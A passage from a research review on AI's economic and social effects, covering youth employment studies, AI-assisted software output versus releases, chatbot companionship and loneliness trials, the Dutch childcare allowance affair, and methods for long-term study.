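Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on Claude conversations, which separates those in which people hand over a task from those in which they work on it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing over tasks was common, but not where collaboration was common. Among workers over 40, employment was slightly higher in occupations with more collaboration. This is close to what the task model predicts, and it is the study's best evidence that AI contributes to the gap.

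Other explanations remain. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, which began to rise a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got almost the same result after allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, although their measure mostly reflects goods-producing industries. Education is a stronger alternative explanation. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points after the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. Anything else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, could account for part of the gap. However, AI is especially good at supplying textbook knowledge, and if employers now value that knowledge less, allowing for education removes part of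 AI's real effect.

Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some of their decline was a return to normal. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020. About 13 of those points reversed the boom, and the other 17 took employment below its 2018 and 2019 level on the same relative measure.

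The size of the gap depends a lot on the sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the most exposed fifth lagged the least exposed by only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, too little to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. The ADP sample contains few very small firms and excludes any that opened after 2021, so it would miss young people who found work at start-ups. The 19% figure describes a large group of established employers well but is a poor estimate for the whole country.

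If AI did cause the gap, neither "substitution" nor "infrastructure" describes the result neatly. Software would have taken over tasks that juniors used to do, which is substitution. But a firm that keeps its experienced staff and stops hiring beginners has also changed its career ladder, and in ten years it will have to find experienced people some other way.

### Denmark and France

Unlike exposure scores, Danish data show which firms use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) draws on a late-2024 survey that asked about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their own use of chatbots and their employers' policies. The paper links their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. It then compares changes since November 2022 between users and non-users, and between workplaces that did and did not encourage chatbots.

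Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they had already earned more before chatbots existed. Comparing changes over time instead gave estimated effects on earnings and hours that were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects of more than 2% in either direction. Even people who used chatbots every day showed no detectable gain.

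Young people's employment in several exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. About 43% of workplaces encouraged them, and the largest decline Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates allow is a third of a percentage point in the share of early-career staff. Multiplying the two figures shows that these workplaces could explain at most 0.14 points of the overall fall of about 0.6 points, or less than a quarter.

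The American and Danish studies both find that young people lost ground in exposed occupations, but they conflict on AI's part in it. Timing may explain some of the conflict, because the Danish records end in December 2024 and the American gap has grown since. It can't explain all of it, since the American gap was already substantial by then. Employers may also have cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. Firms without chatbots might then have cut back as much as firms with them, and a comparison between the two would show no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard consider such effects and think they are small, partly because the 11 occupations kept a steady 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark. That is good evidence about workers in general but weaker evidence about the youngest, who are too few to change the total much.

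The French evidence is less detailed. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry's DG Trésor, concludes that existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption of AI remains modest. It does note an apparent slowdown in young people's employment, and reports that the first redundancies attributable to AI have been mainly in finance and IT, which are among the most exposed industries.

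A general hiring slump may be part of the explanation. In the American payroll data, hiring has slowed since 2022 for every age group and at every level of exposure, which may hurt young people most because more of them are looking for a first job. A slump alone would not explain why young Americans' employment grew in the less exposed occupations and fell in the more exposed ones. AI and a slump could both be contributing, to different degrees in each country.

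Employer surveys give mixed evidence on how AI affects employment. Genre and Parpais report that French firms, in a survey of about 7,000, expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. In a euro area survey, however, Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms using AI more intensively expected their employment to grow faster. Both can be true, because a thriving firm may buy more AI and hire more people while believing that AI reduces the number it needs. DG Trésor also warns that the reasons companies give for redundancies are not always reliable, since some use AI as a cover for other motives.

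### Customer service

Chatbots should be most able to replace people who answer routine questions for a living. In the ADP records, employment in customer support has fallen among the youngest workers, but it stayed fairly stable or grew among older customer service representatives, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Substitution alone doesn't easily explain this difference, because a chatbot that answers routine questions saves time for experienced workers as well as beginners. Employers may be keeping experienced staff for difficult cases and letting the number of beginners shrink.

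Early-career employment in customer support fell in Denmark too, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no sign that workplaces that encouraged chatbot use accounted for the decline. Their estimates for single occupations are imprecise, so they could have missed a modest effect in customer support.

### More code than finished software

Programming is the best field for comparing AI's effect on a task with its effect on the final product, because programmers' tools record nearly every step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The officer chose to measure output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024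 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed when the order came, but output rose by about 12% when a developer began to use AI, and rose further as they used it more. Hao He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months, and estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. The rest of the doubling occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, so AI (through better models, for example) or something else could have caused it.

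The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers were not meeting the public target by splitting each change into several small ones, the easiest way to cheat. The increase was largest in new features and bug fixes. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The company was also close to an ideal case because it did not limit developers' spending on AI. Monthly spending on Claude Code, one of its two main tools, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

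A pull request must go through later stages of production before customers can use the code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through these stages on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone.

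| Measure | What it counts | Change after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Text added or altered | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | Saved bundles of related changes | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects | Separate collections of code worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | Versions made available to users | 1.3 times |

So coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, and releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links, meaning that the stages people still do by hand limit what the automated stages can achieve. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. (This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. At zero it can't at all.)

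A simplified calculation shows how severe a limit that is. Suppose a finished product needs only code and human review, with equal weight, so that

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

which is the standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25. If code and review both start at 1, so does output. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times the code raises it by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it further. Doubling the code and the review together doubles output.

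### Whether better organisation would close the gap

On this account, software companies are in the dip of the productivity J-curve, and releases will catch up once the companies have reorganised reviewing and testing. The company that ordered a doubling shows that reorganisation can help. Its total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew only by half, so it handed much of the reviewing to AI, and developers' changes kept getting through. The share of pull requests reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%.

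But part of this reorganisation was less human review. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which rules out a sudden collapse in quality, though the records did not cover outages or how hard the code will be to maintain. Programmers also learn from each other through review, so a beginner at this company may be losing practice much as surgical trainees did.

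Several other explanations for the gap don't involve organisation. The amount of work in a line or commit varies, and an agent may write 200 lines where a good programmer would write 40. Release counts, on the other hand, can understate gains. If a team releases a new version every month and AI doubles the number of features in each one, users get more but the number of releases stays the same. Developers may also adopt an AI tool just as they start a big project, which produces code at once and a release months later. Demirer and colleagues reduced this risk by matching developers on their recent activity and by running the same test on coding tools without AI, but such checks can't remove it completely.

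There may also be little demand for the extra software. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces and found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. A growing share of new apps found hardly any users. These apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. Reorganising the software company would not give anyone more hours in the day to use its products. (The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where demand may be much stronger.)

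The gap is therefore good evidence that writing code was never the only constraint on software output, and weaker evidence that a better process would close it. Researchers could test the organisational explanation by comparing companies that use the same AI tools. If the explanation is right, releases should rise faster at companies that have rebuilt their reviewing and testing, and customers should use those releases.

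### What job counts can settle

Employment records are the best evidence for or against mass replacement. If AI were putting people out of work across the American economy, payroll data on millions of employees should show it, and up to June 2026 they did not. Job counts can also reveal simple substitution in a single occupation. For example, if call centres halved their staff and the remaining workers did the same job as before, a headcount would capture most of the change.

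Employment statistics are bad at detecting changes in what a job consists of. ADP's records sort job titles into a list of occupations that dates from 2010, and a programmer who wrote code in 2022 and now supervises AI agents stays in the same category. The performance engineers who took over crash safety at car companies in the 1990s and the design engineers who lost power to them would probably all have counted as engineers.

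In Gao and Huang's analysis, about a third of the steps in an average occupation are generic ones such as reviewing, documenting and following up. If AI took over these steps everywhere, every job title could survive even though each job involved less work. They offer this only as a hypothesis, and they counted steps without measuring how long each takes.

Job advertisements reveal more about what jobs involve. Hilman and Koltai (2026), in *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?*, analysed AI-related vacancies in ten countries and found that about three quarters to four fifths were in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Employers asked for AI skills most often in entry-level jobs. The study covered only advertisements that mentioned AI or data work, so it can't show how ordinary jobs are changing.

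Economists reply that they can study new tasks and reorganisation within their approach. A rise in N already represents new tasks in the task model. *New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor and three colleagues, traced new tasks over a much longer period and found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Demirer and colleagues modelled the whole production chain and estimated how tightly its stages depend on each other.

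The Danish study makes this reply more convincing because its questionnaire measured new tasks directly. About 8% of chatbot users whose employers had done nothing about AI reported entirely new tasks, compared with roughly 17% where employers had taken some initiative. Around a third of these tasks involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another quarter involved fitting AI into the workplace. Most users put the time they saved into other work. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. The infrastructure view predicts this kind of effect on people who don't use the technology.

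The interpretation of the Danish figures has also changed. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reported the same 2% limit on earnings and hours, and presented it as a challenge to predictions of imminent disruption. In the 2026 version, Humlum and Vestergaard argue that pay and hours have stayed flat because employers have absorbed AI by rearranging tasks. If they are right, employment figures can stay flat even when work changes a good deal. They would also stay flat if work had changed very little, so flat figures alone aren't evidence of reorganisation.

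The economists' reply is right about tasks but less convincing about roles. The task model describes how much work people do and what they earn, but not who asks whom for help. The radiology departments at Suburban and Urban had the same kind of scanner and the same two occupations, but technologists largely ran the scanner themselves at one and took orders for months at the other. A job count would not have shown this difference.

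A difference may take years to affect pay or employment. Even if it must eventually affect one of them to be very important, as an economist could argue, current statistics may not show it yet. Technologists who learned to interpret scans had a skill that another hospital might pay for years later. Likewise, if American firms have hired too few beginners since 2022, they may have to pay much more for experienced staff in the 2030s. Payroll records would show the shortage then, when the people who missed their first job would be in their thirties.

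## How AI enters daily life

Payroll records cover only paid work, so they can't show whether people now ask a chatbot what to cook, how to word a complaint to the landlord or whether to leave a partner. In *The Whale and the Reactor*, the political theorist Langdon Winner argues that technologies become "forms of life", a term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In his account, people first use a device for a particular purpose, then gradually arrange their days, skills and expectations around it, until using it is "second nature" and they can hardly imagine living without it.

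Winner noticed computers beginning to change teaching when a student came by on the day essays were due and said, "It crashed this morning." The student had written the essay on a shared computer that had broken down, but Winner thought the student meant that the essay's argument had fallen apart. Students now had a new excuse, and Winner, who did not yet keep essays on a computer, had to decide when to accept it.

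Television had gone much further. Winner thinks it is only trivially true that anyone who dislikes it can turn it off, because colleagues and schoolmates will go on talking about last night's programmes. Winner complains that people choose a device because it is cheaper or more convenient than the last one, with little thought to what else will change, but does not believe that technology dictates how they live.

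If other people's expectations have changed, or people who do without a technology are at a disadvantage, that is better evidence of a form of life than frequent use. Frequent use is weak evidence because someone can use an electric toothbrush twice a day for 20 years and still easily go back to an ordinary one.

| Older practice | Sign of frequent use | Sign of a form of life |
|---|---|---|
| Looking something up | People ask a chatbot several questions a day | Shops and public offices stop answering questions in any other way |
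| Asking a friend | People ask a chatbot for advice about a quarrel | Friends find it odd, or a nuisance, when someone asks them instead |
| Writing alone | People draft personal letters with AI | Readers expect polished letters and take a clumsy one as a lack of effort |

An AI company's records can show the signs in the middle column. The signs in the right column mostly concern people other than the user, so researchers have to look for them elsewhere.

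### What people use AI for outside work

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of personal use, found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. About 10% of the world's adults used ChatGPT by July 2025, though that figure is now well out of date. The study used data from 1.5 million conversations on consumer plans, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Because it left out accounts that employers pay for, it probably overstates the personal share of all use.

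*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier data in which practical guidance made up 28.8% of ChatGPT use, seeking information 24.4% and writing 23.9%, while only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. In mid-2026, 84% of the study's own American participants still used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics they discussed.

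A small share of messages can matter a good deal to the person who sends them. If someone writes 98 messages about recipes and spreadsheets and two about a divorce, only 2% of the messages are personal. Counting people instead of messages gives a much higher figure. In the survey described in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet had a significant emotional or social involvement with AI.

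Usage records also don't show what people would have done without AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash might otherwise have searched the web, phoned a sister or waited for it to go away. The message looks the same in all three cases, but AI replaces a search engine in the first, replaces a conversation in the second, and adds something new in the third.

### Two surveys of young people

The polling company Gallup and a laboratory at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The Russian newspaper Век, in *Исследование* (2026), gives the number of participants as 15,925. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 82% had used AI to look something up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The 33% could include people who had tried a companion once as well as people who talk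 to one every night.

Habits varied a lot between countries. Only 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and around 35% in Japan and Italy. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship highly, but only 12% of the Poles did.

Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit, surveyed 1,211 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 65% had used AI in their free time. Its Youth AI Safety Institute reports in *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) that the figure rises from 36% of 9-year-olds to 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds. The most popular chatbots, however, officially require users to be at least 13. Nearly half of teenagers used AI at least weekly.

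Few of them were enthusiastic, however. Only 11% of teenage users and 15% of younger ones enjoyed AI "a lot", the widest gap between use and enjoyment for any screen medium in the survey. When the researchers asked which one platform the children couldn't live without, 4% chose ChatGPT, while 66% of those under 13 and 32% of teenagers chose YouTube. This question is close to Winner's own test, and AI does badly on it. But infrastructure may always do badly on such questions, since hardly anyone would name the water supply as a favourite part of their home.

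Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend on how a survey defines "companion". In an earlier Common Sense survey, 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used one, more than twice Gallup's figure. Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* reports that only 33% of the same teenagers had used one for social interaction and relationships. About a third of the users had discussed a serious matter with an AI companion instead of a person, which is more direct evidence of a change in habits than either total.

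### Whether companions make people lonelier

In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. Gallup's researchers warn that they can't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both.

The third possibility is easy to underestimate. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young people have just moved to a new town, and that using an AI companion has no effect on loneliness. Half of the newcomers are lonely and half use a companion, so 50 of the 100 users are lonely. Among the other 800, 10% are lonely and 25% use a companion, so 20 of the 200 users are lonely. Altogether, 70 of the 300 users are lonely (23%), compared with 110 of the 700 non-users (16%). A survey would show a clear link between companion use and loneliness even though the companion had not made anyone lonelier.

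Studies differ on whether using AI companions is linked to higher or lower well-being. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions. But *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which people who used AI companions had higher well-being, especially if they were lonely.

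Following the same people over time gives somewhat better evidence. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later reported more emotional isolation, measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, when people felt less connected, they later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The evidence for each direction therefore comes from a different measure. An event such as a break-up could also affect both loneliness and chatbot use over the same months.

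In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, for an average of 12 months. At the end, those who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Because the researchers measured all three at the same follow-up, they can't show which came first. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. Among those who still used chatbots, more described them as companions than a year earlier, so some people seem to start using a chatbot as a tool and later come to see it as something closer to a friend.

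A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. *No Better Than a Notebook* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes how psychologists assigned nearly 300 first-term university students to text a fellow student they didn't know, chat with a supportive AI companion or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only those who had texted a person were less lonely, as *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) also reports. The AI companion didn't make students lonelier.

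That comparison may have favoured the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the students had briefly met their partners face to face, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. It also cites experiments in which AI companions temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did. A companion could plausibly make a student feel less lonely for an evening without helping them make friends over the term.

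### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. This is a small effect, enough to move someone in the middle of the group past about 4% of the others. The two-week group also met people in person more often. The researchers found no significant change in mood, general well-being or time spent working. Two weeks after participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness remained, at 0.16 standard deviations.

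Most participants used AI for practical tasks, so the result can't mainly be about people who treat it as a friend. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would normally have asked AI. Someone who asks a chatbot how long to boil an artichoke may miss out on a chat with an aunt, even if they weren't looking for company. Still, only 7.7% of the answers about social life mentioned turning to people in this way, and 42% reported little or no change.

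The trial has some weaknesses. About 26% of the one-day group had dropped out by the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and all participants knew how long they had to go without AI. The researchers also changed their main analysis from the one they had announced in advance, although the original method gave similar estimates. Anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week could not take part, so the trial left out the people most likely to rely heavily on it.

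The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. This is consistent with habits forming around AI over the years, though people who signed up early may also differ in other ways.

In Winner's terms, the experiment switched off one television while the neighbours kept theirs on. Participants' friends, teachers and employers could still use AI and presumably expected the same of them as before. The experiment can show how a person's own use of AI affects them, but it would miss most of the signs in the right-hand column of the table.

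### People who never chose the system

The AI users in these studies all chose to open a chatbot, but other algorithmic systems affect people who made no such choice. On social media, software determines which posts each person sees first, often by predicting what will hold their attention. People choose to use the service but seldom choose how it ranks posts. EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, but they can keep the profiled feed as the default.

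Credit scoring leaves people with less choice. A credit score predicts from records of debts and payments whether someone will repay, and a person who needs a mortgage can't easily avoid being scored. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Loan applicants are in a similar position to the freelancers whose platform rated them by rules they could not see, except that a freelancer can try another platform, an option that people claiming public benefits don't have.

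### The Dutch childcare allowance affair

The Netherlands pays working parents part of the cost of childcare. The tax administration's benefits office pays this allowance in advance, using parents' own estimates of their income and childcare hours, and settles the difference later. Even honest parents often have to pay something back.

From 2013, the office used a risk classification model to help choose which applications to check. The model had learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), staff got no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

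Officials, not the model, decided who had committed fraud and how much they owed, and they also found suspects in other ways. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families whose payments officials had stopped because they suspected the families' childminding agency. Politicians had demanded a tougher approach to fraud after a 2013 scandal over false benefit claims by people from Bulgaria.

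Officials and judges read the law in a way that made small errors ruinous. Suppose a family's childcare cost €10,000 a year, with the state paying €8,000 and the parents owing €2,000. If the parents could prove that they had paid only €1,500, under a proportionate rule the office would have recognised costs of €9,500, cut the allowance to €7,600 and reclaimed €400. Instead, it could reclaim the whole €8,000, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this until October 2019. Officials also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which denied them an ordinary repayment plan. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

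In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the office's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax administration €2.75 million. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and criticized ministers, Parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned in January 2021. The state promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each, and tens of thousands of people have since qualified for compensation.

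The worst harm in the affair came from the combination of a biased model and a disproportionate law, so the common description of it as an algorithm that ruined families puts too much of the blame on the model. If the office had picked applications to check at random, nationality would not have made non-Dutch parents more likely to be checked, but families with small errors would still have faced enormous debts. Under a proportionate law, the biased model would still have discriminated, but an error would usually have cost a family a few hundred euros.

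The parents never used the model, and most can't have known it existed. They had arranged their jobs and household budgets around an allowance that the state had come to administer partly with the model. No survey of AI use would have counted them. Yet the model, though far simpler than current AI models, contributed to more upheaval in their lives than a chatbot is likely to cause.

### Non-users and people who stop

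Winner mentions a young man who liked long walks at night in San Diego, where the police repeatedly arrested him as a suspicious character. The US Supreme Court ruled in his favour. He had broken no law, but in a city where everyone was expected to drive, walking had become something he had to explain. Herders in Lapland who preferred skis had a similar experience once most other herders had snowmobiles.

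There is little sign so far that people who avoid AI in their private lives face anything like this. In the United States, Britain and Canada, nearly half of the young people in Gallup's survey had never used AI or had used it no more than a few times in the past month. Non-users are too common there to seem strange. They are also a mixed group, since some may object to AI, some have no use for it and some have parents who forbid it.

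Some people stop using AI after they start. In Zhang and colleagues' follow-up, 108 of the 439 participants had stopped using Character.AI, though some may have moved to another chatbot. Those who had used it intensively were more likely to continue. In the deactivation trial, people who had gone two weeks without AI later reported using it less than the other participants did, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

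### A new way of life or a popular service

The simplest account of personal AI use is that people have added a popular service to their existing habits. They still scroll through videos and see their friends. About 93% of the young people in Gallup's survey had at least one strong in-person friendship. When regular users gave up AI for two weeks, their working hours did not detectably change, although the researchers did not measure how much they got done.

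Winner thinks that most changes in everyday life are versions of older patterns. Asking a computer a question, for example, is much like asking a person. Parents have always found ways to keep children occupied, and cartoons were another way to do it, but Winner still thinks it mattered that parents began to use television for this.

For adults, the simple account currently fits the evidence better. The strongest evidence against it is that some people went back to asking friends and relatives when they lost access to AI. This suggests AI had replaced some conversations without anyone deciding it should. The effect was small, but a trial that removes AI from one person at a time can't show what happens when a whole group of friends stops asking each other for help.

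The argument that AI creates a new form of life is stronger for children. Adults who give up AI can return to older ways of finding things out and asking for help, but a child who starts using it at nine may never have learned them. More than a third of the 9-year-olds in Common Sense Media's survey had already used an AI chatbot or companion.

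## How to study the long-term effects

It will take at least a decade to find out whether children who start using AI at nine ever learn the older ways of looking things up and asking for help. Experiments and fieldwork on AI have mostly lasted between a day and two years. Payroll records go back further, but they don't cover what happens between people at work. Researchers need to follow the same people and organisations for years to see whether AI is becoming infrastructure. They also have to decide early what to record, because they can't observe an office as it was before AI once it has adopted the software.

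### What Barley and Beane think is wrong with the research

In *How Should We Study Intelligent Technologies’ Implications for Work and Employment?*, their chapter of Barley's 2020 book, Barley and Beane criticise other researchers for taking an isolationist view of technology and a reductionist view of work. Isolationists study one device and ignore the stack of technologies it needs. Reductionists break a job into separate tasks, count how many a machine could do and use the count to predict what will happen to employment.

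A case at the accounting and consulting firm KPMG illustrates the trouble with studying a device in isolation. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, recounts how KPMG took an AI assistant that the company SAP sells with its business software and gave it 200,000 pages of notes on past moves from one software system to another. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. KPMG's competitors can buy the same assistant, but they can't buy its archive, or the work of deciding which of three million documents were worth including. A researcher who studied only the assistant would expect every buyer to get similar results. (The World Economic Forum published the case, and collections of this kind probably include few failures.)

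Managers who treat AI as a self-contained product often underestimate the organisational work it needs, according to the Journal of Management Studies' *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence*.

According to Willems and colleagues, Barley and Beane object to reductionism because counting tasks makes AI's effects look the same everywhere, although past research found few consistent effects of technology on employment. Counting tasks also makes researchers less likely to notice differences between workplaces. This criticism was fairer in 2020, before economists such as Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers about new tasks. But even their study did not record who asks whom for help, which is what Barley and Beane would most want to know.

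It isn't even obvious what researchers should count. In research by Bick and colleagues that Castellacci cites, 7% of American firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, but 17% said they used it in some business function. Castellacci proposes studying each AI application separately, meaning a particular technology that an organisation uses in a particular function for a particular purpose. Of 44 recent studies of firms, only four recorded what the AI was for. Better lists of applications would improve surveys a good deal, but they still wouldn't show how working relationships change. A company could fill one in accurately without noticing that its trainees had stopped asking senior colleagues for advice.

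### Following one technology along a timeline

*Beyond design and use* (Bailey and Barley, 2020) proposes that researchers coordinate their studies around one technology or set of technologies and follow it along a timeline. Bailey and Barley think that discussions of AI and work give too little attention to variation, power, ideology and institutions, and the timeline includes all four. The table applies the timeline to an AI agent that does bookkeeping.

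| Stage | What researchers might ask | Where they might look |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Who gains if accountants buy agents, and what do these people want accountants to believe about bookkeeping? | Investors' documents, advertisements, trade fairs |
| Design | Whose way of keeping accounts did the designers take as normal? | The supplier's offices |
| Implementation and use | Why do two offices use the same agent differently? | Several accounting offices |
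| Institutional change | Do exams, insurance policies or rules about who may sign accounts change? | Professional bodies, insurers, regulators |

Bailey and Barley also want the findings from the last stage to influence promoters and designers, so that later technologies benefit society more. This is the most ambitious part of the proposal, because a supplier has little reason to redesign a profitable product when a sociologist finds that it weakens training, unless customers or regulators care too.

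The timeline also depends on researchers being able to recognise the technology throughout. Ultrasound machines improved over 20 years but remained ultrasound machines, whereas a bookkeeping agent may keep its name for five years while its underlying model, the tasks it can do and the supplier's plans for it all change. Researchers may therefore do better to follow an activity, such as preparing company accounts, and record which technologies people use for it each year.

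In *Automation and the future of work*, Howcroft and Taylor ask instead what shapes automation and its predicted effects, and they reject the technological determinism behind much of the current debate. Their approach, the social shaping of technology, puts economics, gender and the state first. Bailey and Barley's timeline also includes power, but mainly the power promoters have at the beginning. In the social-shaping view, power affects every stage, and much of it belongs to people who have never promoted a technology.

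In accounting, for example, an agent saves more money where bookkeepers are well paid, just as American factory owners had more reason to reorganise once wages had risen. If most of the bookkeepers are women and their employers regard the work as routine, what they know about individual clients may go unrecorded until they have left. Where a government makes businesses send invoices electronically in a standard format, much of the work of automating data entry is already done. A researcher who studied only the agent would credit it with changes that came from wages, prejudice or tax law.

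Social shaping has a weakness too. If everything shapes technology, the approach can explain any outcome after the fact. Researchers can reduce this problem by predicting outcomes in advance, for instance that offices in high-wage cities will cut junior posts sooner than offices elsewhere that use the same software.

### Obstacles

When Barley and Orlikowski drafted their first joint paper on technology and institutions in 1999, most workplace technology was hardware that people could see and software that developers could understand. A single organisation usually commissioned and installed it. Barley and Orlikowski now think that long fieldwork is becoming harder, because online work often has no single place for a researcher to visit. A bookkeeper at home, a reviewer in another country and an AI agent running in a rented data centre might together prepare a company's accounts.

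Researchers have found some ways around this. Massa and O'Mahony secretly observed the websites and chatrooms where activists organised protests. Vaast and Pinsonneault read data scientists' online forums without joining in, to see how their idea of their profession changed. But a researcher who watches in secret can't ask anyone what a message meant, and the people in the chatroom haven't agreed to take part in a study. Secret observation would be indefensible in an accounting office, where messages concern clients' money.

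Companies also keep their algorithms secret, and even developers often can't explain what a machine-learning model does. Researchers who study work can still learn a lot from records of what people put into a system, what came out and what they did with it, as long as someone shares those records.

Suppliers may replace a model several times during one study. If trainees stop asking their seniors about tax rules in the spring, their habits may have changed, or a new model may have begun to give better answers. Researchers can set aside 200 old cases with known answers and test every new version on them. If the trainees' behaviour has changed but the score hasn't, the new model is probably not the reason.

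Researchers already have trouble finding people unaffected by AI for experiments, and this is likely to get harder in a study that lasts years. They can compare offices that use more AI with offices that use less, but they should not call the second group unaffected.

Researchers can also lose track of participants in a long study. For *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), a large research organisation gave 550 employees Copilot licences and surveyed them repeatedly, at first every two weeks. The researchers had to treat the two survey periods they analysed as separate samples, so they could not follow individuals from one to the other. Comparing such samples can be misleading. If 60 of 100 employees find a tool useful and 15 of the other 40 stop answering, the share of respondents who find it useful rises from 60% to 71%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

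Karasti and Blomberg, in *Studying Infrastructuring Ethnographically*, argue that research on information infrastructure should not be confined to small, short studies. Small studies are popular for good reasons, since a doctoral student can afford one and finish it. Longer ones need teams and funding that outlasts a single grant. Lack of interest may also be a problem. *Fading into insignificance* (2026) argues that mainstream organisation theorists have left intelligent technologies out of their theories altogether.

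### Starting with the hidden work

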